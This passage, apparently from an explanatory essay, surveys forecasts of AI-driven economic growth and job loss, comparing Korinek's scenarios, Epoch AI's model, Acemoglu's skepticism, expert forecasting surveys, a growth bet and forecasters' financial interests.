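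The fifth assumption isn't always necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Nearly all the extra growth comes from automating existing work and investing in more equipment. Explosive research probably matters more for keeping growth that high for decades.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which economic growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. That model assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, whereas Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. By the task formula, if displaced workers stayed idle, making 30% of tasks free would raise output by at most 73% at the higher elasticity and 17% at the lower one. The larger gain could support several years of very fast growth, but the smaller would be used up in about a year.

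Moll has bet on his view, though Imas isn't a party to the bet. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays $40,000 to a charity if, by the end of 2033, American output per person, after inflation, rises within a single year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise the philosopher William MacAskill pays him $10,000. Two other people have each bet $25,000 on fast growth against Andrew Ho, who stands to lose $200,000.

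At these odds, betting on fast growth pays off on average if its chance is above 20%, so MacAskill could take the bet even if he thought he would probably lose. He would narrowly win in 2030 under the extreme scenario and wouldn't come close under the substantial one. The result will show who was right about growth, but an economy could grow by 5% a year while millions lost their jobs.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

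Some economists doubt that AI will be able to do most valuable work. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) contrasts Korinek with Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to raise American productivity by only 0.71% over ten years. Acemoglu thinks AI learns easily when success is simple to measure, as in transcribing audio, but not when it depends on context, as in teaching teenagers. Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuous range of difficulty and that AI will gradually learn to do harder ones.

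Shenk proposes watching wages to see who is right. If copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds steady, he thinks the evidence would favour Acemoglu. But tradespeople's pay also rises in Korinek's extreme scenario, because AI takes over office work before manual work. Nurses and teachers would be a better test, since Korinek's model counts both as cognitive workers.

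Most of the disagreement among experts seems to be about the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026, asking for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and works as cheaply and reliably as they do. It outperforms all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and it can negotiate a book contract.

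Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). If it happened, the median economist expected the economy to grow just 3.5% a year in 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%, and AI would cause about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs. So these economists expect most people who now work to keep working for at least 20 years after AI can do most jobs.

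Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that differences between the scenarios explained only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts. The rest came from different views of what would happen within the same scenario. This is good evidence that better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle the argument. However, the rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence. Some respondents may also have pictured a weaker AI than the scenario describes, as did some of the economists Shulman met.

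In their written explanations, the economists mostly discuss how long new technologies take to spread. They cite the decades that electrification and computers took to raise productivity, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Amodei also expects a delay, but only of a few years. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the disagreement is over whether people in 2030 use AI for 20% or 60% of what it can do.

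Even if AI were capable and firms adopted it quickly, forecasters could still disagree about what customers would pay for. If spending moved to live performances and human carers, the economy would grow more slowly but lose fewer jobs than if customers were happy with machines. This may explain part of the gap between the economists and another panel, which expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports that the panel's median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

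Forecasters are also often answering different questions. The AI Impacts survey covered what machines could do, and the 2026 panel left out physical work. Neither covered when people would stop being employed. The closest to that is the economists' forecast that 55% of adults will still be in the labour force in 2050, which is very far from a takeover of every job. But the different questions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

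### Who gains from which forecast?

Several of the people who predict the fastest change have money at stake. Amodei and Douglas work for Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AI. Investors will pay more for an AI company if they expect it to transform the economy. The study by Korinek and colleagues also comes from Anthropic, although its modest scenario would disappoint those investors.

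Moll and Imas offer a less cynical explanation. They think people in AI see their own work changing quickly and assume the rest of the economy will follow. That would help explain Anthropic's staff survey, since AI already writes most of the company's code. Economists could make the opposite mistake, because they have never seen an economy at the technological frontier grow by 15% a year for long.

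AI companies have information that outsiders lack, and a commercial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting organisations be independent of the companies they make predictions about, and that outsiders test the most influential models. Anyone can already do some of this testing on Korinek and colleagues' model by changing its assumptions online and seeing the effect on jobs.
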